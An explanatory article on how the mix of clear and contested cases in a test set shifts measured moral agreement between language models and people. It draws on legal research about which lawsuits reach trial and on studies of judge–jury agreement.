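# How the selection of contested moral cases distorts measured agreement between humans and AI

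## What an agreement rate measures and why the mix of cases matters

Human–AI moral agreement is the extent to which an AI system's moral judgments match people's judgments about the same situations. Researchers study it mostly in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people ask these programs for moral advice and companies let them act with less and less supervision. Evaluators usually show the system a set of written cases, compare its verdicts with human ones, and report the percentage that match. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared the model's answers with a reference standard, such as the judgments of online volunteers, paid workers or experts.

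The agreement rate depends on the cases as well as on the AI. Evaluators rarely pick cases at random. Many choose disputed cases because obvious ones seem to teach little, and others collect whatever people argued about online. Either practice can change the rate a lot even when the AI stays the same.

### From a written case to a percentage

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, followed the standard procedure. They chose 500 cases from ETHICS, a public collection of short moral scenarios, taking 100 from each of five areas: everyday right and wrong, duties and the excuses people give for neglecting them, justice, comparisons of welfare, and character. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, and the verdict most of them gave became the majority label. The researchers then gave several language models the same cases and counted how often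 each model's verdict matched that label.

The agreement rate is the share of cases on which the AI's verdict matches the human verdict, which here is the majority label. In one of the justice cases, a seller thinks he deserves good publicity from a customer because he sold the customer a nice truck. All the human judges found this reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 found it unreasonable, which lowers all three models' agreement rates. Their rates were between 88.3% and 88.9%.

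This calculation ignores how divided the judges were, so a case decided two to one counts as much as a unanimous one. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) includes this information. The researchers collected 1,618 personal conflicts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Each conflict had 32 judgments on average. The researchers recorded its consensus level, which is the share of people who gave the majority verdict and runs from 0.5 (an even split) to 1 (unanimity). Contested cases have a low consensus level and clear cases have a high one. No natural cutoff separates them, so the researchers sorted the cases into bands 0.1 wide. A group of cases with similar consensus levels is called a stratum.

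With only a few judges per case, the consensus level is a rough estimate. Suppose people at large split 60 to 40 on some question. Three randomly chosen judges will be unanimous 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), making the contested case look clear. About 35% of the time, at least two of the judges will come from the 40% side, so the majority label will be the verdict that most people reject.

### Where the cases come from

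The test set is the cases on which an evaluator measures agreement. The target population is all the cases the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about, such as every moral question that users put to a chatbot in a year, or every complaint that an automated moderator has to settle. The selection rule is whatever determines, by design or by accident, which cases enter the test set.

These terms apply to AI testing in general. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) audited ten widely reused benchmarks, the standard test sets that researchers use to compare AI systems. None of the ten concerned morality. Seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of the population their builders had started from. Random sampling would be a safeguard, but it is rare. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that items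 were chosen purely at random in 7.0% of them, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get.

The selection rule for a moral test set is sometimes explicit. For *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) assembled 135 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole and deliberately included extra posts on which the forum had split. They were studying how people react to controversy, so they needed examples at every level of it. Because of this selection, the share of contested cases among the 135 can't be used to estimate the share on the forum. Machidon and colleagues kept scenarios that seemed to depend on moral considerations and dropped those that a reader could settle from factual plausibility or surface wording. They acknowledge that the result is a filtered set.

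A selection rule can also have no obvious connection to disagreement. Russo and colleagues worried that language models had memorised posts from r/AmItheAsshole during training, so they had a model rewrite 22,451 posts and kept only the 7.2% that the model never recognised as coming from the forum. We can't know whether the posts they kept are more or less contested than the ones they discarded until someone compares the two sets.

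### The weighted average

One piece of arithmetic connects the selection rule to the agreement rate. Divide the test set into strata. Let $w_k$ be the share of cases that fall in stratum $k$, and let $a_k$ be the agreement rate within that stratum. The overall agreement rate $A$ is then

$$A = \sum_k w_k\, a_k .$$

The formula needs no assumptions because it only adds up the matches in each stratum and divides by the total number of cases. The AI and the human labels together determine the $a_k$, and the selection rule determines the $w_k$.

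Suppose a model agrees with the majority label on 97% of clear cases and 60% of contested ones. In a test set of 1,000 cases, 10% of them contested, it matches the label on 873 of the 900 clear cases and 60 of the 100 contested ones, and scores 93.3%. If half of the cases are contested, it matches on 485 clear cases and 300 contested ones, and scores 78.5%, even though its agreement rate on each type of case is unchanged. The gap between any two such scores is the difference in the contested share times the difference in agreement between clear and contested cases, here 0.40 × 0.37 = 0.148, or 14.8 percentage points.

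Comparisons between models are no safer. Suppose that a second model agrees on 93% of clear cases and 75% of contested ones.

| Contested share of the test set | First model (97% / 60%) | Second model (93% / 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.3% | 91.2% |
| 20% | 89.6% | 89.4% |
| 30% | 85.9% | 87.6% |
| 50% | 78.5% | 84.0% |

The ranking reverses when about 21% of the cases are contested. Two honest evaluators with different selection rules could therefore publish opposite rankings without either miscounting.

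The same formula works for any way of grouping cases. Machidon and colleagues report that Claude matched the majority label on 91% of the everyday cases but only 82% of the justice cases. Its overall score of 88.9% is the average over the five areas, weighted equally because the researchers picked 100 cases from each. If half of the cases had been about justice and an eighth had come from each of the other areas, Claude would have scored about 86%.

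Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, analyze ordinary benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, coding and medicine, using a continuous difficulty scale from 0 to 1 instead of strata. The benchmark score is the model's success rate averaged across difficulty levels, with more weight on levels that have more questions. Of 25 popular benchmarks, 10 departed markedly from an even spread of difficulty. The paper proposes an even spread only as a default for evaluators with no target population in mind, so the uneven weights in these 10 benchmarks are an error only if they differ from the weights the evaluator wanted.

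Doctors have known since the 1970s that diagnostic tests have a similar problem. A test makes most of its mistakes on patients near the cutoff between healthy and ill, so its measured accuracy depends on how many such patients the study includes. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates this with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. When researchers compare obviously infected hospital patients with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test detects 97% of infections and correctly clears 97% of the uninfected. In the general population, the figures fall to 72% and 92%. In this example, selecting clear cases makes the test look more accurate than it would be in the general population.

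### Whether agreement really falls on contested cases

The 97% and 60% in the example are invented. The mix of cases matters only if agreement differs between strata, and whether it does is an empirical question.

Russo and colleagues offer the most direct evidence. They asked a model about each dilemma as many times as there were human judgments of it, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the model with the share from people. The two shares were close when the consensus level was above 0.9. Near an even split, they were about 0.34 apart for OpenAI's GPT models, which often gave the same verdict on a dilemma nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

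That measure is not an agreement rate, though, and part of the pattern would appear even in a model that always chose the majority answer. Such a model would differ from the human share by 0 on a unanimous case and by 0.4 on a case that people split 60 to 40, even though it matched the majority label on both. So the study shows that models fail to reproduce human division, but this measure doesn't show how often they choose the minority answer.

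Average agreement can be high even when agreement on one group of cases is close to chance. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five language models. In their quick-answer mode, all five gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed, compared with the 5 expected from coin flips. Overall pairwise agreement was therefore 0.79 × 100% + 0.21 × 54%, or about 90%. If half the scenarios had been disputed, it would be 77%. The 100% is true by construction because Madur sorted the scenarios by the models' own verdicts. The comparison also included no human judgments.

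Agreement can also be lower on clear cases than on contested ones. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares the advice that language models and Reddit users gave to people with relationship trouble. The more strongly a thread's commenters favoured leaving the partner, the more the models' advice differed from the top human comment. The gap was 0.17 among posts where at least half of the comments favoured leaving, and 0.34 where at least 80% did. The models stayed cautious even though these posts included clear abuse and discovered infidelity. Advice to leave is not quite a moral verdict, but if agreement rates followed the same pattern in some domain, a test set full of contested cases would make the AI look closer to people than it is. An evaluator has to measure agreement in each stratum before saying whether a selection rule has raised or lowered the overall rate.

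### Selecting cases and selecting people

A test set consists of cases and judgments on those cases, which Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026) call scenarios and labels in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*. The scenarios and labels can come from different sources. One part of the Scruples dataset takes both its stories and its verdicts from Reddit. Another part pairs actions from those stories and uses new judgments from laypeople about which action is worse.

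The judges can be unrepresentative even when the cases are not, and vice versa. Clausen and colleagues examined 45 datasets and traced most of them back to three, all of which depend heavily on Reddit and paid online workers. Reddit's users are mainly young men in North America. Machidon and colleagues note that their five judges share a broadly Central European background. An evaluator could fix this by asking a wider range of people about the same cases, but the selection of cases would be as lopsided as before, just as choosing cases at random would not broaden a narrow panel of judges.

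In practice the two problems are connected, because the level of consensus depends on both the case and the people judging it. A question about what grown children owe their parents might be clear in one country and contested in another, so a new panel can move cases between strata as well as change their labels. Judgments can also depend on what people see beforehand. In an experiment with 2,159 participants, Chen and colleagues showed some people how the forum had divided on a dilemma. These people then switched verdict or lost confidence in 15.9% of their responses, compared with 5.3% in a control group that didn't see the division. Labels from a forum where voters can read earlier comments may therefore reflect other people's influence as well as independent judgment.

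The human labels may also be morally mistaken, so a high agreement rate does not show that an AI's verdicts are correct. An AI that matched every majority label in a society that accepted slavery would have an agreement rate of 100%. Machidon and colleagues therefore treat the majority label as a practical point of comparison rather than as moral truth. Snoswell and colleagues argue that many moral questions have no single correct answer, because people can reasonably disagree about them. Better sampling can make an agreement rate an accurate measure of how often the AI and a given group of people reach the same verdict across a given population of cases, but it cannot settle whether that group judged well, which is a question for moral argument.

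Legal scholars have worked on the sampling half of the problem since 1984. As Klerman and Lee (2025) recount in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, close disputes are more likely to reach trial, so the disputes tried are not a random sample of all disputes. Lawsuits are only analogous to moral test sets, but a plaintiff's win rate and an AI's agreement rate are both averages weighted by the mix of cases, so the legal research on what can be inferred from cases selected for being close is relevant here.

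## Why the lawsuits that reach trial are not typical disputes

Most lawsuits end without a trial. In the United States, about two-thirds settle, so no court decides who was right, and judges end many others early on written motions. A researcher who studies trial verdicts therefore sees only the few disputes that did not end earlier. Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that these few "constitute neither a random nor a representative sample" of all disputes.

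If we compare lawsuits to a moral test set, all disputes are the target population, the disputes that reach trial are the test set, and negotiation between the two opponents is the selection rule. Priest and Klein worked out how this rule would affect the share of trials that plaintiffs win.

### How a dispute ends up at trial

Priest and Klein place every dispute at a position $y$ on a line. In an accident case, $y$ measures how careless the defendant was. The court finds for the plaintiff if $y$ is at or above the decision standard, $y^*$, and for the defendant if it is below. The verdict involves no luck, so the plaintiff's true chance of winning is always either 0 or 1.

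The parties can't see exactly where their case lies. The plaintiff's estimate is $y_p = y + \epsilon_p$ and the defendant's is $y_d = y + \epsilon_d$. The two errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures the typical size of an error. Each side knows that its estimate may be wrong, so it turns the estimate into a probability that the plaintiff will win. Call the plaintiff's probability $P_p$ and the defendant's $P_d$.

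Whether they settle then depends on money. Let $J$ be the damages that a winning plaintiff receives, $C$ the two sides' combined cost of a trial, and $S$ their combined cost of settling. The plaintiff will accept any settlement worth more than the expected award after costs, and the defendant will pay anything less than the expected award plus costs. Priest and Klein assume that the parties settle whenever some payment would suit both, so they go to trial only when

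$$P_p - P_d > \frac{C - S}{J}.$$

A lawsuit reaches trial only if the plaintiff and the defendant both estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning, and the plaintiff's estimate is higher by more than the saving from settling divided by the damages.

In an example from Klerman and Lee, the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the standard and the defendant's falls one standard deviation to the left. The plaintiff sees a 50% chance of winning and the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%, a gap of 34 percentage points. If both estimates move two standard deviations to the left, the plaintiff's figure drops to 2.2% and the defendant's to 0.1%, a gap of only about 2 points. The parties disagree about the facts as much as before, but this far from the standard the disagreement hardly affects who they expect to win.

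Suppose the damages are $100,000, and each side would spend $15,000 on a trial or $3,000 on a settlement. The threshold is then $24,000/$100,000, or 24 percentage points. In the close case, the plaintiff wants at least $38,000 and the defendant will pay at most $28,000, so they go to trial. In a clear case that favors the plaintiff, the plaintiff puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 99.9% and the defendant puts it at 97.8%. The plaintiff would accept $87,900 and the defendant would pay up to $109,800, so they settle.

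With the same sums, a dispute that lies exactly on the standard has a 29% chance of going to trial. (Each side's estimated probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the plaintiff's exceeds the defendant's by more than 0.24 with probability 0.76²/2.) The chance falls to about 7% for a dispute two standard deviations from the standard, in either direction, and to about 1% at three. The parties settle close cases less often, so these cases are overrepresented at trial even though nobody deliberately selects them.

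### Why Priest and Klein expected plaintiffs to win half of trials

If both sides estimate accurately, $\sigma$ is small and only disputes very near the standard go to trial. A narrow enough strip around the standard contains about as many disputes in its right half as in its left, whatever the distribution looks like further out. Plaintiffs win only the disputes in the right half, so their share of wins approaches 50% as $\sigma$ approaches zero, provided the two sides have the same amount at stake.

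The law can therefore become much more favorable to plaintiffs without changing their win rate at trial, so verdicts can be misleading evidence about the law. Suppose a legislature changes the legal standard so that plaintiffs would win many disputes they would previously have lost. Both sides notice the change and settle the newly clear cases for larger sums. The disputes that still go to trial are close to the new standard, and plaintiffs again win about half of them.

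Priest and Klein thought American litigation was close to this limit. Only about 1% of lawsuits reached trial, and they inferred that the other 99% settled. Later researchers found that judges decide many lawsuits on motions, so the settlement rate is nearer two-thirds. Outside the United States, the settlement rate is often 20% or lower.

Klerman and Lee also find a mistake in how the 1984 article estimated the settlement threshold. Priest and Klein set it at one-third because American plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a contingent fee, typically a third of the client's recovery. But under a simple contingent fee, the lawyer takes a third of a settlement too, so the plaintiff saves nothing on the fee by settling. The estimate also leaves out the defendant's costs. Real courts are therefore probably some way from the limit, so selection is only partial and the win rate still depends on what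 the whole population of disputes looks like.

### Five hypotheses and what became of them

People often use "the Priest–Klein hypothesis" to mean the 50% prediction alone. Klerman and Lee distinguish five claims, which have fared very differently.

| Hypothesis | Claim | Current standing |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes | Holds in nearly all models, and most evidence supports it |
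| Fifty-percent limit | As both sides' predictions become perfectly accurate, plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50% | True in the original model and some later ones, but real courts are probably far from the limit |
| Fifty-percent bias | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True only for some distributions of disputes |
| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of trials | True in the original model, with partial support from data |
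| No inferences | Win rates at trial reveal nothing about the law or the people who apply it | Largely false |

Priest and Klein supported their claims with graphs and simulations. Formal proofs came only 32 years later, when Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, proved the trial selection, fifty-percent limit and asymmetric stakes hypotheses for any distribution of disputes that is continuous, bounded and positive everywhere on the real line.

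The fifty-percent bias hypothesis is more fragile, because it concerns courts that are not at the limit. Suppose there are 1,000 disputes, 500 on each side of the standard, so that plaintiffs would win half if all went to trial. If the disputes plaintiffs would win lie mostly near the standard and the ones they would lose are more spread out, perhaps 120 of the first group and 80 of the second go to trial. Plaintiffs then win 60% of the trials, so selection has moved the win rate away from 50%.

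Stakes are asymmetric when one side has more to lose, as when a doctor accused of malpractice could lose a reputation as well as money. Such a defendant will pay extra to settle a doubtful case and will risk a trial only when fairly confident of winning, so plaintiffs should win fewer than half of the trials. Klerman and Lee cite a 1996 study by Daniel Kessler and colleagues that compared many types of case. Plaintiffs' win rate was 3.8% lower where defendants had more at stake, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

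Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, showed that trials can yield valid inferences under all the standard models, including the original one. Their result contradicts the no-inferences hypothesis, which holds that trial win rates reveal nothing about the quality of cases. That hypothesis would have been the most damaging to legal research if it were true. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue had already tested it on employment discrimination suits. They reasoned that people who lose a job in a recession struggle to find another and so bring weaker cases. Under the hypothesis, the win rate would have stayed the same in recessions, but it fell.

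### When one side knows more than the other

Priest and Klein assumed that both parties are equally uncertain about the case. Often, though, one party knows much more. A driver who hit a cyclist knows whether he was looking at his phone, but the cyclist may not. From the mid-1980s, economists built models in which this private information causes negotiations to fail.

An invented example shows how the selection of cases for trial affects win rates. Suppose 100 plaintiffs each sue for $100,000. A trial costs each side $10,000, and a settlement costs nothing. Half of the plaintiffs have an 80% chance of winning and the other half have a 20% chance, so plaintiffs would win 50% overall if every case went to trial.

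Suppose that only the defendants know whether their case is good or bad, and that each plaintiff makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. A defendant with a bad case will pay up to $90,000 and a defendant with a good one up to $30,000. If the plaintiff demands $30,000, every defendant pays. If the plaintiff demands $90,000, the defendants with bad cases pay and the others go to trial, which leaves the plaintiff with $50,000 on average. The plaintiff therefore demands $90,000. Only the cases with good defences reach trial, and plaintiffs win 20% of them.

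Now suppose that only the plaintiffs know how strong their cases are, and that the defendant makes the offer. A plaintiff with a strong case will refuse anything below $70,000, while one with a weak case will accept $10,000. Offering $10,000 costs the defendant $50,000 on average, including the trials that follow, while offering $70,000 costs $70,000. The defendant therefore offers $10,000, the weak cases settle, and plaintiffs win 80% of the trials. The disputes and the law are the same in both versions, so the difference between 20% and 80% comes entirely from who held the information.

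Keith Hylton showed in 1993 that the better-informed party generally wins more often at trial. In 1996, Steven Shavell proved that plaintiffs can win at any rate, depending on the mix of cases. Both results are consistent with trials being a selected sample, but they remove the reason to expect selection to pull win rates towards 50%.

Trials are not always close cases. Lee and Klerman point out that when only one side is informed, extreme cases are more likely to go to trial. Close cases become important again when each side has some information and the two sides' information is correlated, according to Klerman, Lee and Liu in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*. That assumption is arguably more realistic for many lawsuits, since both parties usually witnessed some of the same events.

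### Comparing trials with settled cases

Testing directly for selection requires knowing how the settled disputes would have ended at trial. Court records almost never contain this information, but a few researchers have found ways around the problem.

Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, had physicians review the files of 1,452 closed malpractice claims from five American insurers. The physicians judged whether a medical error had caused the patient's injury, regardless of the legal outcome. Only 10% of the claims that involved an error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. As a result, errors were behind 63% of all the injury claims but only about 43% of the ones that reached trial. Someone who looked only at trials would wrongly conclude that most malpractice claims involved no error.

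The Priest–Klein account of close cases doesn't explain this result well, because leaving out the judgments that reviewers had marked as close calls barely changed the differences between the two groups of claims. Private information and asymmetric stakes fit better, because doctors often know whether they made a mistake and have reputations to protect. The reviewers could see how each claim had ended, which may have influenced them even though the researchers told them to ignore it. But a second analysis of the same claims, *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"* (Studdert and Mello, 2007), found that an undeserving claim was more likely to be paid, or a deserving one to go unpaid, when the reviewers thought the question of error was a close call.

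Thirteenth-century England provides an even more direct comparison. Victims prosecuted most crimes themselves, and many dropped the charge in return for payment. From 1239, royal judges often disregarded these settlements and asked the jury for a verdict anyway. The jurors were local men expected to know about the case already, so they could give a verdict without the prosecutor's help. The judges had not announced the policy, so many defendants settled believing this would protect them from trial.

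Klerman's *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* compares the verdicts in 60 settled cases and 123 litigated ones from 1239 to 1263. Juries found the defendant guilty as charged in 82% of the settled cases but only 37% of the litigated cases. (Klerman and Lee's 2025 review accidentally swaps the two percentages.) The rate across all 183 cases was 52%, so a historian who had only the litigated cases would underestimate the conviction rate by 15 points.

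Juries could also find a defendant guilty of only part of the accusation, such as a beating but not a theft. Selection moved the conviction rate away from 50% only if these verdicts don't count as convictions. If they do, the rate was 75% in all cases and 67% in the litigated ones, which is closer to 50%. Selection lowered the conviction rate under either definition.

Klerman's explanation is that defendants had more to lose than prosecutors had to gain. A convicted defendant usually paid a fine to the king, and the prosecutor got none of it. In one case, Ivo Quarel struck another man with a hatchet, dragged him through a window and framed him for theft. The two settled, but the jury convicted Ivo anyway, and he owed the king forty marks, or about $40,000 in 2011 money. Defendants who expected to lose therefore had good reason to settle. They may also have known more than their accusers about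 their own guilt, and Klerman acknowledges that the results also fit models in which one side has private information.

The records lack a verdict for 68 of the 128 cases that the parties certainly settled, and in another 100 cases it isn't clear whether the parties settled or the prosecutor gave up. Jurors may also have treated a settlement as a sign of guilt. Klerman finds that the difference remains large under the most plausible assumptions about the missing data, though other assumptions could erase it.

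Evidence from New York gives less support to the idea of a selection effect. Courts there require lawyers who work for contingent fees to file a statement of the amount recovered at the end of each case, even if it settles. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) examined the statements for 2004 to 2013. Of these cases, 84% had settled, and the average recovery was almost the same in settled and litigated cases. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) found that recoveries in the two groups also had very similar distributions.

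If weak claims had gone to trial while strong ones settled, the settlements should have been larger on average. The researchers therefore suggest that selection may have been small or absent, and their model without selection fits the data. They also show that generalised versions of the Priest–Klein and private-information models fit just as well. The New York data are an important exception to the general pattern, but we can't conclude from them that the trials were a random sample.

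Other researchers, who lack data on settled cases, compare courts or types of case in which different shares of disputes go to trial. In a 1995 study by Joel Waldfogel, which Klerman and Lee describe as one of the most sophisticated of these, plaintiffs won close to half of trials where only around 10% of disputes were tried, but win rates often departed widely from 50% where trials were common. Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, also found support for the fifty-percent limit in about half a million observations from Taiwan, where fewer than a quarter of lawsuits settle. These results suggest that the limit describes a real tendency, but they give no reason to expect a 50% win rate in an ordinary court. Nearly all studies that simply check whether plaintiffs win half of trials find that they don't.

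### Forecasting lawsuits before they end

A win rate of 50% can come from a hundred evenly matched cases or from fifty sure losses and fifty sure wins. Priest and Klein's theory is about the chances of winning that the parties saw while negotiating, which can't be worked out from verdicts alone. Two studies from 2026 used machine learning to estimate those chances in individual cases.

Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, collected 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 American states. At each filing, their system estimated the probabilities of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement from what was then on the record. They trained it on the earlier 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. It predicted the right outcome for 61% of the test documents, while always guessing "settlement" would have been right for 45%.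 To measure how hard a case was, the researchers used the entropy of the forecast,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is 0 when the system is certain and about 1.10 when all three outcomes look equally likely.

Long lawsuits were harder to predict from their first filing, while easy ones tended to end early and drop out of the data. As a result, average entropy rose from about 0.77 for documents filed at the start of a lawsuit to about 0.88 for those filed furthest into one. Among cases of the same final length, the increase disappeared. A researcher who sampled only late documents would therefore get an unusually hard set of cases, even though no single case had become harder.

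About a quarter of the documents with the clearest forecasts came from cases that later settled. The share rose to more than half at low to intermediate entropy and fell to about a third for the least predictable documents. The decline at the uncertain end fits Priest and Klein, but they would also expect clear cases to settle most readily, and the clearest cases settled least often. Lera and colleagues suggest that many clear cases are never seriously contested. A defendant who is sure to lose may not respond, and a judge may dismiss a hopeless claim. If so, court judgments would include too many of both the clearest and the most uncertain cases.

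Part of this pattern follows from the measure. Settlement is one of the three outcomes in the forecast, so a forecast with maximum entropy always gives it a probability of one-third, while the most certain forecasts are mostly of a win or a loss. The researchers propose repeating the analysis with a measure that leaves settlement out.

In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model on fifteen years of United States Supreme Court filings, oral arguments and decisions, then tested it on the term that began in October 2024. The model predicted 82% of case outcomes correctly, and its probabilities were well calibrated, so outcomes it gave a 75% chance happened about 75% of the time. On average, it gave a 65% chance that the Court would reverse the lower court, and few cases looked like a sure loss for either side.

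That is roughly what Priest and Klein would expect after adjusting for the justices' choice of which appeals to hear. The justices tend to choose decisions they want to overturn, so the cases are selected a second time, after the parties have made their own choices. The test covered only 56 cases, and Stiglitz did not make the same forecasts for disputes that ended in the lower courts. The study therefore shows that most Supreme Court cases were uncertain, but not how much more uncertain they were than those disputes.

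Stiglitz also found that the model was right about 90% of the decisions the Court issues in June, at the end of its term, compared with 67% of those from March to May, even though the June decisions are often the most controversial. Many controversial cases divide the justices along familiar ideological lines, which makes the result easy to predict. The forecasts were right in eight of the nine cases decided 6–3, but in only six of the ten decided 7–2. These numbers are small, but they show that contested cases aren't necessarily hard to predict. If the justices were a panel of moral judges, a 6–3 case would have a consensus level of 0.67, yet a forecaster who knew the panel could match its majority label most of the time.

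Legal research has established that lawsuits that reach trial differ from those that settle, but how they differ depends on the selection mechanism. Trials can be unusually close because the parties disagree most about close cases, or unusually favourable to defendants because liable defendants settle. Evaluators who choose disputed moral cases aren't bargaining over money, so they can't assume that either mechanism applies to their test sets. The legal research still gives them good reason to suspect that the cases they chose differ from the ones they left out.

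## What agreement between judges and juries shows about selected cases

Unlike a win rate, an agreement rate requires two verdicts on the same case. The closest legal equivalent of a human–AI agreement rate comes from studies that asked judges in jury trials how they would have decided the case alone. The judge and jury hear the same witnesses, and the studies include only cases that went to trial. These studies apply to AI only by analogy, since judges and jurors are all human and have a duty to apply the law.

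### Two verdicts on each trial

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel collected questionnaires from 555 American judges about 3,576 criminal trials from the 1950s. The judges wrote down the verdict they would have given without a jury, and Kalven and Zeisel compared it with the jury's. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of the study with 318 felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington, D.C., and Maricopa County, Arizona. This time the judges were told to record their verdict before the jury announced its own, and the jurors filled in questionnaires too.

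| Judge and jury | 1950s trials | 2000–2001 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge convicts, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge acquits, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| **Agreement rate** | **78%** | **75%** |

When judges and juries disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. Much of their agreement could have arisen by chance, because both convict most defendants. Spencer (2006) calculates in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* that they would still have agreed in 62% of trials if they had decided independently at the same conviction rates.

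The agreement rates also depend on how researchers treat hung juries, which fail to reach a verdict. Kalven and Zeisel counted each one as half a conviction and half an acquittal. According to *The Hung Jury*, their only basis was an experienced prosecutor's estimate that about half of these cases end like an acquittal in practice. Counting every hung jury as a disagreement lowers the agreement rates to 75% and 70%, while leaving hung juries out raises them to 80% and 77%. An evaluator has to make a similar choice when an AI declines to give a verdict.

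### Clear trials and close ones

For 1,191 of the trials, Kalven and Zeisel also asked the judge whether the evidence was clear or close, and whether the case was easy or difficult to understand. Saks (1981), in *Small-Group Decision Making and Complex Information Tasks*, reprints the rates of disagreement, which give these agreement rates:

| Evidence | Easy to understand | Difficult to understand |
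|---|---|---|
| Clear | 91% of 618 trials | 92% of 57 trials |
| Close | 59% of 406 trials | 61% of 110 trials |

Judges and juries therefore agreed in 91% of all clear trials and 59% of all close ones. The overall rate was 77% because 43% of the trials were close. We can work out the rate for a different mix by reweighting, which means weighting each stratum's rate by its share of the target population. The agreement rate would have been 88% if 10% of the trials had been close, and 66% if 80% had been close.

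Farrell and Givelber (2010), in *Liberation Reconsidered*, point out that Kalven and Zeisel's first questionnaire, which covered the other 2,385 trials, never asked whether the case was close. For those trials, Kalven and Zeisel apparently called a case close when the judge attributed the jury's disagreement with him or her to both evidence and values. Only cases with a disagreement could qualify, so these trials can't be used to test whether close cases produce more disagreement. The 1,191 trials don't have this problem, although a judge who knew that the jury had disagreed might have been more likely to call the evidence close.

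Eisenberg and colleagues asked both judges and jurors to rate the evidence for conviction from 1 (weakest) to 7 (strongest). Their published counts give the following agreement rates, without hung juries:

| Evidence for conviction | Sorted by the judge's rating | Sorted by the jurors' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (1–2) | 81% (21 of 26) | 62% (18 of 29) |
| Medium (3–5) | 70% (104 of 149) | 68% (102 of 149) |
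| Strong (6–7) | 86% (97 of 113) | 95% (92 of 97) |
| All rated trials | 77% (222 of 288) | 77% (212 of 275) |

Suppose the evidence is strong in 80% of a caseload, medium in 15% and weak in 5%. The estimated agreement rate is 83% using the judges' ratings of the evidence and 89% using the jurors' ratings. Both sets of ratings give 77% for the trials that took place, but they differ by six points for this caseload.

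They differ partly because each rating reflects the rater's own verdict. Jurors rated the evidence after the trial, and people who have just convicted someone have a reason to remember the evidence as strong. Juries had convicted in 95 of the 97 trials where jurors rated the evidence as strong, and judges would have convicted in 112 of the 113 trials where they gave that rating. An evaluator who sorts moral cases into clear and contested ones would do better to use ratings from people whose verdicts are not part of the comparison.

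### Why agreement falls in the middle

Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that juries demand stronger evidence than judges do. In trials where the judge rated the evidence 4, judges would have convicted 65% of the time and juries convicted about half the time. At a rating of 5, the figures were more than 90% for judges and nearly 80% for juries. In other words, the two have different boundaries, where a boundary is the point on a scale of cases where the verdict changes. If two deciders applied their boundaries with perfect consistency, they would disagree about every case between the boundaries and agree about all the others. A sample with many cases in that range would have a low agreement rate even if neither decider ever misread the evidence.

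Kalven and Zeisel had a different but compatible explanation. They attributed 54% of disagreements to different readings of the evidence and 40% to the jury's feelings about the law or the defendant. They argued that jurors follow the law when the evidence is clear, but that close evidence "liberates" them to act on their own values. For example, a juror who thinks a law is too harsh can resolve a real doubt in the defendant's favour without openly defying the judge.

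However, their information about jurors' motives came entirely from judges. Farrell and Givelber used the questionnaires from 2000 and 2001 to check it with jurors. They found that factors outside the law affected judges as well as juries, and that the pattern of disagreement was more complicated than the liberation hypothesis predicts. If so, judges as well as juries depart from a neutral reading of the law. Similarly, an AI and a human majority may disagree about a contested case in a moral test set because they weigh values differently, even though both understand the case.

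### A contrary report from civil trials

One report appears to conflict with these results. According to *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, Kalven and Zeisel found that judges and juries agreed in 79% of personal injury cases, and that the rate was the same in easy and difficult cases. If that is right, the mix of cases might not affect agreement in civil trials.

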